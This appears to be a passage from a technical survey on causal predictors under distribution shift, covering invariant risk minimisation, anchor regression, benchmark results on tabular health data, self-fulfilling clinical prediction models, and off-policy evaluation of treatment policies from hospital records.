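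A missing cause that influences only the outcome does less harm, because the predictor still has the right coefficients for the causes it includes. The missing cause acts as noise, and the error stays the same until that cause's distribution changes. For example, if a hospital predicts a drug's concentration in the blood without recording kidney function, the error changes when the hospital starts to admit older patients. Indirect causes can be an unsafe substitute for direct ones. If an alarm prompts a nurse to raise a dose, the alarm predicts the dose only while the ward has enough nurses to respond.

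When the input is an image, it is unclear what the causes are. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that causation presumably operates between the things a camera records, not between pixels. In a chest X-ray, the pixels that show pneumonia are effects of it, so a model restricted to direct causes could not use the image at all. A model would first have to find features in the image whose relation to the disease is stable across hospitals. Even a feature that reflects only the state of the lungs may predict pneumonia differently at two hospitals if the disease is much more common at one of them.

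Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data cannot show whether the relation will stay stable in the next environment. They doubt that anyone could prove a useful result about unseen environments without assuming this kind of stability.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

The worst case in the theorem includes sensor readings of a billion and blood pressures that no human could have. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose anchor regression for more realistic shifts. It needs a recorded variable $A$, the anchor, that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital or the year. For a predictor $bX$ with prediction error $r_b = Y - bX$, anchor regression chooses

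$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; E\big[(r_b - E[r_b \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(E[r_b \mid A])^2\big].$$

The last term measures how much the errors differ systematically between values of the anchor, for instance by being too high at one hospital and too low at another. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary regression, and a larger $\gamma$ penalises these differences more.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this penalised training error equals the worst error over a specific set of shifts. With a single anchor, the set contains shifts in the same direction as those the anchor produced in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times their typical size. Even ordinary regression is therefore somewhat robust, as *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also notes, because it covers shifts as large as those in the training data.

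In the blood pressure example, the formula gives $b^\gamma = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma = 5$ gives 1.29, which lies between the ordinary regression coefficient and the causal coefficient. The table shows the average squared error when a change in diet shifts blood pressure by a given amount. The shifts in the training data had size 1.

| Shift in blood pressure | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal coefficient |
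|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The guarantee for $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts up to about 2.2, and the causal coefficient does better than anchor regression only for shifts beyond about 3.5. Anchor regression therefore seems more sensible for a hospital that expects moderate changes.

The guarantee holds even if the anchor influences the outcome or a hidden confounder directly, rather than only through the inputs, although anchor regression can then no longer recover the causal coefficient. The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the anchor produced in training. If a group of hospitals differ in their patients' ages but all use the same scanner, using the hospital as the anchor protects against a change in age but not against a new scanner. Choosing $\gamma$ also requires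 guessing how large future shifts will be.

### Testing every set of inputs

Hospitals and robot makers rarely know the full causal graph. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) applies the theorem in reverse. If the complete set of direct causes has a stable relation to the outcome, any set of inputs with an unstable relation cannot be that complete set. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

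1. For every possible set of inputs, fit a regression in each environment.
2. Reject the set if the coefficients or the size of the errors differ significantly between environments.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every set that survived.

The table shows the method applied to the robot arm in three environments, with enough data to remove sampling error. The commands have variance 3 in the second environment, and the sensor is broken in the third.

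| Inputs in the set | Normal use | More varied commands | Broken sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of $Y$ is 2 | variance of $Y$ is 4 | variance of $Y$ is 2 | rejected |
| Command | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | kept |
| Sensor | $0.89X_2$ | $0.94X_2$ | $0$ | rejected |
| Both | $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$ | $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$ | $X_1$ | rejected |

Only the command survives, which is the right answer. Nobody had to tell the method what had changed in each environment.

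Peters and colleagues prove that, if each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most $\alpha$, the reported inputs are all true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A false cause can be reported only if the method has rejected the true set of causes. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but the method may report no causes. Without the environment with varied commands, the empty set would also survive, since a broken sensor does not change how the arm moves. The empty set contains no inputs, so the method would name no causes. It would also name none with data from a single hospital.

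Reporting nothing is a cautious answer to a question about causes, but it is of little use for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose the surviving set that predicts best, which is riskier. If the training data did not include a broken sensor, both the command alone and the command with the sensor would survive. Their method would choose the command with the sensor because its error is lower, at 0.2, and the error would jump to 4.2 when the sensor broke. Small datasets add to the risk because they weaken the test, which can then fail to reject unstable sets.

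Peters and colleagues show that an analyst may split one dataset into artificial environments using a variable that the outcome does not influence. An analyst predicting complications could therefore split patients by year of arrival, but not by length of stay. Complications keep people in hospital, so splitting by length of stay can make a true cause look unstable. The number of sets of inputs to test doubles with each added input, as with the causal graphs of de Haan and colleagues, so testing all of them soon becomes impractical.

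### Learning stable features from images

Testing sets of inputs is hopeless for images, where the stable quantity may be a complicated function of a million pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues try to learn it directly. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, trains a network $\Phi$ that turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor $w$ that turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the aim is

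$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e .$$

The same final predictor must be the best possible in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the best weight to give the colour green differs between the countries. A network that satisfies the constraint should therefore ignore the background and rely on the animal's shape.

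For linear systems, they prove that a predictor satisfying the constraint in enough sufficiently different training environments also satisfies it in all the others. The number required grows with the number of input dimensions, though two were often enough in their experiments. They left the theory of the nonlinear case open.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the method fails with too few environments. In the paper's model, each case has some features with a fixed relation to the label and $d$ unstable features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. Even with unlimited data from each environment, a linear version of the method finds the right predictor only if there are more than $d$ environments. Each environment in effect adds one equation that the weights on the unstable features must satisfy. With $d$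 environments or fewer, some combination of those features satisfies every equation and also lowers the training error, so the method selects it. For example, a model of X-rays with 1,000 unstable features would need data from more than 1,000 hospitals.

The result is worse in the nonlinear case, where Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly on almost all the training data and almost satisfies the constraint. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, however, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained without the constraint. If the misleading relations reverse there, it can be wrong in more than 95% of cases. The proof does not show that training will find such a predictor, but a method meant to guarantee safety under large shifts should rule it out.

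The practical version has another flaw. The full constraint is hard to enforce, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that checks only whether multiplying the output by a constant would reduce the error in each environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which this check is too weak. In a medical version of that case, half of all patients might have a disease with two yes-or-no signs. The stable sign is wrong for 10% of patients at every hospital. The unstable sign is wrong for 20% at one training hospital, 25% at another and 90% at the hospital where the model is used.

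At the new hospital, a predictor that uses only the stable sign has a loss of 0.18 (half the average squared error). Ordinary training gives 0.28. With the penalty at full strength, the method gives 0.38, because it relies on the unstable sign even more than ordinary training does. Adding training hospitals does not help as long as the unstable sign is wrong for fewer than 28% of patients at each. The method does work on other examples, including the one Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce it. A developer cannot tell from the training hospitals alone whether the method will work at a new one.

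Kamath and colleagues also found that small sampling errors can ruin the result. In a case with three environments, they changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as a finite sample would. With the constraint fully enforced, the method used neither sign and gave every patient the same answer. A weaker penalty is less fragile, but there is no principled way to choose its strength.

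### Do adaptable agents have to learn causes?

All these methods start from causal ideas and try to obtain robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024) go in the opposite direction in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proving that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. If regret is zero under every shift in the set, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph over all variables that affect success, including its probabilities. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with error that grows in proportion to the regret.

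The proof treats the agent as a black box and looks for the points at which its decision changes. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to treat patients for an infection that it cannot observe. Treatment gains 1 unit if the infection is present and costs 1 unit if it is absent. An experimenter wants to know $p$, the chance of infection after vaccination. She tells the agent that a patient has been vaccinated with probability $q$ and is otherwise certain to be infected. The expected gain from treatment is

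$$(1-q) + q(2p - 1).$$

She raises $q$ until the agent stops treating. If it stops at $q = 0.625$, the gain must be zero there, so $p = 0.2$. She has learned from the agent's choices that $P(\text{infection} \mid \text{do}(\text{vaccination})) = 20\%$, without asking it about vaccination. She can learn the rest of the model by repeating this with other interventions.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

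- The agent must do well under all mixtures of interventions that set or transform individual variables, including variables it cannot observe. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.
- The agent needs a good policy for each shift. If it has no new data to learn from, somebody has to tell it what has changed.
- Some shifts must change the best decision. Otherwise one fixed policy would always be enough, and the agent's choices would reveal nothing.
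- The decision must not influence the environment variables that determine success. A diagnosis qualifies, but a series of drug doses or arm movements does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they have not proved it here.
- Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the theorem makes exceptions for some finely tuned environments.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. She cannot experiment on the new patients, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could match her across all such changes would need the same knowledge.

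Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the view that robustness and causal knowledge go together, but it does little to favor any particular way of building machines. It does not show that designers must put the causal model in by hand, that the agent must store it as a readable graph, or that the agent can learn it from little data. A huge network trained on millions of robot recordings could meet the theorem's conditions as well as a small causal model could. The vision-language-action models that became more robust on LIBERO-Plus may have learned part of a causal model, although the benchmark covers far fewer changes than the theorem requires.

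The theorem also limits large networks. Models with opposite causal directions can fit any number of records equally well, like the two that Bengio and colleagues compared. Without further assumptions or data from interventions, no learner can identify the right model, so none can guarantee a good decision under every shift.

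## Whether causal predictors do better on real data

The worst-case theorem does not show how often real populations differ enough for a causal predictor to do better. Nastl and Hardt looked for such cases in 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) and found none. Other researchers have since disputed what that result means.

### Sorting the inputs

In each of the 16 tasks, a model uses one row of a table of records to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes or whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. About half the tasks concern health, and the rest cover employment, education, social benefits and voting. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on data from some environments and tested them on data from another. For hypertension, they trained the models on people of lower weight and tested them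 on people who were overweight or obese. For hospital death, they tested the models on patients insured by Medicare, the American public scheme mainly for people over 65.

They sorted the inputs with the help of published research and a doctor. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Some inputs were clearly effects of the outcome, and others had no obvious causal link to it.

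For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure and past strokes counted as effects.

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Effects of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
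| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | none |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

### All inputs won every time

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, within statistical error, the models with every input were the most accurate in both the training environments and the new one. The models with arguably causal inputs came next, and those with causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new environment than the models with every input did. They lost clearly less only in the hospital death task, where they predicted that every patient would survive.

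Even inputs that are effects of the outcome raised accuracy in the new environment when added to the causal ones, in all five tasks that had them. On their own, however, they did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

The narrow causal set is not a fair test of the theorem, which requires all the direct causes. Age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight are unlikely to predict hospital deaths well, and in seven tasks the causal models mostly gave the same prediction for everyone. The arguably causal set is a better stand-in for the direct causes. Its accuracy fell by about as much as that of the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining inputs did not make accuracy visibly more stable.

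Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in classifying the inputs could explain the result, by moving single inputs between sets and trying 500 random subsets for most tasks. Subsets beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better at new schools when their inputs left out which skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support the claim that causal predictors do better.

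One possible explanation is that the environments differ mainly in how common each combination of inputs is. The best classifier for one environment is then also the best for another, and standard methods often come close to that classifier on tables with few inputs.

### Invariance methods on diabetes and readmission

Nastl and Hardt tested five methods designed to find stable relations, including invariant risk minimisation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments, which tends to favour a weak invariance penalty. A developer without data from the next hospital faces the same difficulty.

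*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports exact figures from reruns of several of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two health tasks. The Group DRO method trains for the worst-off group in the training data.

| Method | Diabetes, training environments | Diabetes, new environment | Readmission, training environments | Readmission, new environment |
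|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 87.7 | 83.2 | 65.8 | 61.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.5 | 82.9 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 42.5 | 43.5 | 50.3 | 50.9 |

The diabetes figure for invariant risk minimisation is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Three runs that predicted diabetes for everyone and two that predicted it for no one would produce almost exactly this average and spread. On three other tasks, the method's accuracy did not vary between runs, which also suggests that the model gave everyone the same answer, as in the example Kamath and colleagues constructed.

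The same arithmetic implies that diagnosing nobody would be right about 82.6% of the time in the new environment. The ordinary network's 83.2% is only about 0.6 percentage points better, so a clinic should not choose a diabetes model on that figure. Nastl and Hardt repeated their comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the groups with and without the condition, and reached the same conclusions.

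Searching for the causes automatically did not work either. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, was practical to run on six tasks. On four of them, including hospital readmission, it found no set of inputs with a stable relation to the outcome. On a fifth it identified no causes. On the sixth, unemployment, it identified two: a person's position in the household and whether they had worked in the past week. The second is a consequence of having a job. A different search algorithm identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

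### Stand-ins for hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. Their main example is a case of Simpson's paradox, the same reversal that made a helpful drug look harmful in the table of treatment and survival. In a hospital version, let $U$ be the severity of a disease, which nobody records, $X$ the dose of a drug and $Y$ the patient's recovery:

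$$X = 0.3U + N_X, \qquad Y = X - 2U + N_Y .$$

Suppose severity is −2 for every patient at one training hospital and +2 for every patient at the other, and both noise terms have variance 1. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug improves recovery by one unit. But the hospital with sicker patients gives higher doses and has worse recoveries, so in a regression on the combined records, each extra unit of the drug is associated with a 0.76-unit decrease in recovery.

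Now add a blood marker that equals severity plus a little noise (variance 0.25). The marker has no effect on recovery. At a new hospital where severity is 4, the true average recovery is −6.8, and the three possible predictors give very different answers:

| Predictor | Formula | Predicted average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on dose | $-0.76X$ | −0.9 |
| True causal effect of dose | $X$ | 1.2 |
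| Regression on dose and marker | $0.86X - 1.84\,\text{marker}$ | −6.3 |

The causal coefficient gives the worst prediction, although it is the right one for deciding whether to raise a dose. The marker improves prediction because it is a proxy for severity, which is missing from the data. Reddy and colleagues also improved predictions by giving the model summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of $X$, which in this example indicates how ill a hospital's patients are. Both approaches work only while the proxy keeps its relation to severity, which a new laboratory method could change in the marker's case.

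The example shows that non-causal inputs can help in this way, but results on real data only partly support this. The next table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments across several tasks. V-REx, another invariance method, penalises differences in error between training environments.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
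| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For boosted trees, the best method, adding plausible causes gained 6.8 points, and adding the remaining inputs gained another 0.3. Three of the other methods did slightly better without those remaining inputs. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so they don't overturn the finding of Nastl and Hardt, who compared tuned models. But they suggest that most of the loss in performance comes from leaving out plausible causes, and that dropping inputs with no causal link makes little difference.

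The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is even weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in the data and treated them as a sign of hidden confounding, but other changes could produce the same shifts. One of their measurements must be wrong, because they estimate that for diabetes the environment provides 2.13 units of information about the outcome beyond what the inputs provide, and a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit. They also asked a language model to list possible confounders, which produces plausible candidates but no measurements.

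The paper's main theorem, which supports learning separate relations for each environment, applies more narrowly than claimed. The proof relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if both are equalities. That happens only in the special case where knowing the environment doesn't change how informative the inputs are about the outcome. The argument about stand-ins does not depend on this theorem.

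### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks did not meet the theorem's assumptions. They examined the three tasks where causal inputs had done worst compared with all inputs: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the supposed causes had an especially unstable relation to the outcome. Place of birth and race, for instance, were associated with different incomes in different regions. Many non-causal inputs had a much more stable relation to the outcome. Either the inputs were wrongly sorted into causal and non-causal, or hidden confounders were at work, and either problem would explain why models with every input did better.

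This objection is largely convincing. The failure to find any stable set for four tasks supports it, although tests on more than 100,000 records can reject a set over differences too small to matter. But the three tasks were selected, and none of them involves predicting a disease or a death. The plots also show instability for one input at a time, while the theorem is about all the direct causes together. The relation between a single cause and the outcome can change just because another cause has become more common.

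Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but question how often its assumptions hold. If experts with access to the medical literature cannot find a stable set of causes in ordinary records, a hospital's data team will probably struggle too. So even if the objection is right about the theorem, it does not justify the advice to select causal inputs.

Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the causal predictor wins:

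$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others, and $s$ is the strength of their link to the outcome. It is 1 in training, and they tested 1 and −1. If $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ and the noise each have variance 1 and $\mathbf{r}$ is unrelated to $x$, the average squared errors are easy to work out:

| Link in use, $s$ | All inputs | Causal input only |
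|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The other inputs are worth including until their link to the outcome has lost half its strength. This result depends on whether the link lasts, not on whether it is causal. The equation computes $y$ from $\mathbf{r}$, so it describes a cause whose effect changes just as well as a misleading correlation.

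### Gains from using causes as a hint

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from the 16 tasks, but it uses causal structure differently. Its system builds new inputs for a prediction model by combining existing ones, for example by multiplying two measurements. It first estimates a causal graph from the data, then favours combinations that involve likely causes, using a bonus that gives direct causes five times the weight of unrelated inputs. It doesn't exclude any input for being non-causal, and it can choose a combination that the graph doesn't favour if that combination predicts better.

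In their controlled tests, Malarkkan and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and checked that the relation between the outcome and its estimated causes stayed roughly the same. At the highest noise level, performance fell by 22% with CAFE and by 59% with GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. Choosing shifts that preserve causal relations favours a causal method. The added noise also resembles a faulty sensor more than a change in the patients, because the recorded outcomes came from the original inputs.

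Their tests on American census data are more informative because nobody designed the shifts between populations. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the positive cases and gives fewer false alarms. Each cell gives the score in the training population and then in the new one.

| Shift | Original inputs | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.81, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.74 |
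| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.39 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.72 |

CAFE did best in all three new populations. GRFG did worse there than the original inputs, so building new inputs from correlations alone can make predictions worse. Part of CAFE's advantage over the original inputs may come from a weak baseline, since its main evaluation used a standard prediction model with default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. Three comparisons on census data are also weak evidence of how well CAFE would work in a hospital.

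Malarkkan and colleagues also tested the method's limits. On a synthetic version of an industrial dataset, CAFE's lead over GRFG shrank from 4.3% to 1.2% as the number of true causes missing from the data rose from one to three. The lead disappeared when they severely changed the relation between the causes and the outcome. CAFE's results are compatible with those from the 16 tasks, because a causal graph can be a useful hint even when it is a poor reason to delete data.

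The best clinical example of a gain comes from a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues, cited by Nastl and Hardt. They trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The shift was real, and nobody chose it to suit a causal method. But the grouping may have worked simply because it matched old labels to new ones, which requires medical knowledge but no causal graph.

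### Sixteen new environments are not the worst case

The theorem guarantees the smallest loss in the worst environment, while these benchmarks mostly report accuracy in one new environment or an average over several. These measures can rank predictors differently. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time at nine hospitals and 50% at a tenth averages 86%, which beats a model that is right 80% of the time at all ten. But the second model is much safer for patients at the tenth hospital.

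Causal inputs lost in all 16 tasks, which is good evidence about ordinary shifts but weak evidence about rare ones. If each task counts as an independent trial, then by the bound used earlier for robot trials, causal inputs could still win in up to 17% of new environments. The true uncertainty is larger because several tasks use the same census survey.

In simulations, Nastl and Hardt increased the size of the shift step by step. Causal inputs gave better predictions only when the shift was large and confined to effects of the outcome. Similarly, in anchor regression, the causal coefficient does better only when the shift exceeds a certain size.

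Average accuracy is a particularly poor way to judge Group DRO, which trains a model to minimize loss on the group where that loss is highest. A fairer test would measure each model's loss at the worst of many hospitals and count a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. None of the comparisons above does this.

### When to leave an input out

A clinic should normally keep non-causal inputs such as symptoms and blood tests, because not being a cause is too weak a reason to remove them.

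A good reason to drop an input is that its link to what the system predicts will probably break once the system is in use, as with the light on the dashboard, or with antibiotic orders if doctors start to wait for the sepsis alarm. Developers cannot detect this with ordinary test data, so they have to ask how each input comes about and whether the system's own decisions will change it. A planned change of scanner or record system raises a similar problem, but recalibrating the input may be better than dropping it.

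If the timing of a break is unknown, Machlanski and colleagues' equation gives a rough guide. Dropping the other inputs lowers the average error if their link disappears in more than half of the places where the system will operate, or reverses in more than a quarter. These thresholds assume that all errors of the same size are equally bad and that nobody notices the break.

Some errors are worse than others when a robot works near people. Suppose a robot predicts where workers will walk partly from their orange vests, and 1% of the people it meets are visitors without vests, for whom the link between vests and paths disappears. In the same equation, using the vest lowers the squared error by one unit for each worker and raises it by one unit for each visitor. The maker should drop the vest if an error about a visitor is more than 99 times as harmful as an error about a worker. That could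 be the case if workers know to keep clear of the arm and visitors don't. None of these benchmarks contains robot data, so the maker would have to measure the link and the harm from each kind of error on its own machines.

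## Choosing treatments from hospital records

The models compared so far predict what will happen to a patient under the care a hospital already gives. They estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, which averages over the treatments similar patients received in the past. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how the outcome depends on the choice, which is the difference between $P(Y \mid X, \text{do}(T{=}1))$ and $P(Y \mid X, \text{do}(T{=}0))$, where $T$ is the treatment. The pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them are one example of how much the predicted outcome under existing care can differ from the outcome under a particular treatment.

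### Accurate predictions that cost lives

A prediction can come true because doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive six months, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

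With invented numbers, for 1,000 patients:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 300 of 500 survive | 200 of 500 survive | 500 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 300 of 500 survive | 100 of 500 survive | 400 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC goes up because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two kinds of patient. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

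A calibration check would reveal the change. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. Here the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% of them now survive. However, good calibration doesn't show that a policy is good either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, any treatment changes it led to made no difference to outcomes.

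A model that helps patients can therefore appear to be failing. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for half of a clinic's 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for the other half. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 200 to 125, but the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. Withdrawing the model because of its lower AUC would raise the number of heart attacks to 200 again.

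The theorems cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no input, an unchanged mix of patients, and a past policy that treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of this case, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. In practice, doctors sometimes use predictions as in the radiotherapy example. They use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This may well be right for those patients, but a score's accuracy cannot establish that it is.

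Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. They recommend instead randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without access to the model and comparing how their patients fare.

### Three conditions, and how intensive care breaks them

Without a trial, researchers have to estimate treatment effects from records. Let $H$ be everything recorded about a patient before a decision, $A$ the treatment given, and $Y(a)$ the outcome the patient would have under treatment $a$. Let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the chance that doctors give treatment $a$ to a patient with history $h$. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) states the standard conditions in this notation.

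1. **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded history, the treatment they received is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. Intensive care breaks this condition when a doctor raises a dose because of a sign that nobody records, such as blotchy skin. The records then contain two patients with the same numbers, and the one who got the higher dose was sicker.

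2. **Overlap.** Doctors must sometimes have given each treatment under comparison to similar patients, so $\mu(a \mid h) > 0$. Doctors almost always give a vasopressor when blood pressure collapses, so the records contain hardly any evidence about withholding it. The problem grows with the number of decisions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divide fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. An 80-hour stay in four-hour steps then has $25^{20}$ possible treatment sequences, or about $10^{28}$.

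3. **A well-defined treatment.** The recorded label must correspond to one treatment, so that $Y = Y(A)$. Sun and Tang record the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step. A patient who needed a high dose for five minutes therefore gets the same vasopressor label as one who needed it for four hours, though the two treatments could have very different effects.

Only overlap can be checked from the records, and then only roughly, because few patients share exactly the same history.

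### Counting some patients five times

If the conditions hold, past patients can stand in for future ones who would receive different care. The simplest form of off-policy evaluation weights each patient by $\pi(a \mid h)/\mu(a \mid h)$. This is the chance that the new policy $\pi$ would have given the treatment the patient received, divided by the chance that the doctors would. The doctors' habits then cancel out:

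$$E\!\left[\frac{\pi(A \mid H)}{\mu(A \mid H)}\,Y\right] = \sum_h P(h) \sum_a \mu(a \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}\,E[Y(a) \mid h] = \sum_h P(h)\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,E[Y(a) \mid h].$$

In the invented hospital from the first section, doctors gave a drug to 20% of 500 mildly ill patients and 80% of 500 severely ill ones. To estimate how many patients would survive if doctors treated everybody, we count each treated mild patient $1/0.2 = 5$ times and each treated severe patient $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times, and leave out untreated patients. Among the treated, 95 mild and 240 severe patients survived, so the estimate is $95 \times 5 + 240 \times 1.25 = 775$ survivors out of 1,000, which matches the 77.5% from the causal formula.

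The price is precision, because a few patients now carry much of the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{100 \times 5^2 + 400 \times 1.25^2} = 320,$$

where $w_i$ is patient $i$'s weight. The hospital has 1,000 records, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 320 patients.

For a series of decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, a patient who received anything else at any step gets a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients keep a nonzero weight if doctors give the recommended dose with the same probability at every step. These patients all have equal weight, so their number is also the effective sample size.

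| Chance that doctors give the recommended dose | After 5 decisions | After 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 90% | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| 80% | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 | 0.001 |

With 12 patients left, nine of whom survived, the estimated survival rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. A policy that mostly agrees with doctors can be evaluated fairly well, but it has little room to improve on them. The records usually contain the least evidence about the policies with large predicted gains.

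To keep more patients in the estimate, Sun and Tang evaluate a blend that follows the new policy 90% of the time and imitates doctors the other 10%. Patients who received a different dose from the one the new policy would give then keep a small weight. Sun and Tang also cap the product of the weights. Both steps make the estimate steadier, but the blend is closer to ordinary care than the policy a hospital would install, and the cap introduces its own bias.

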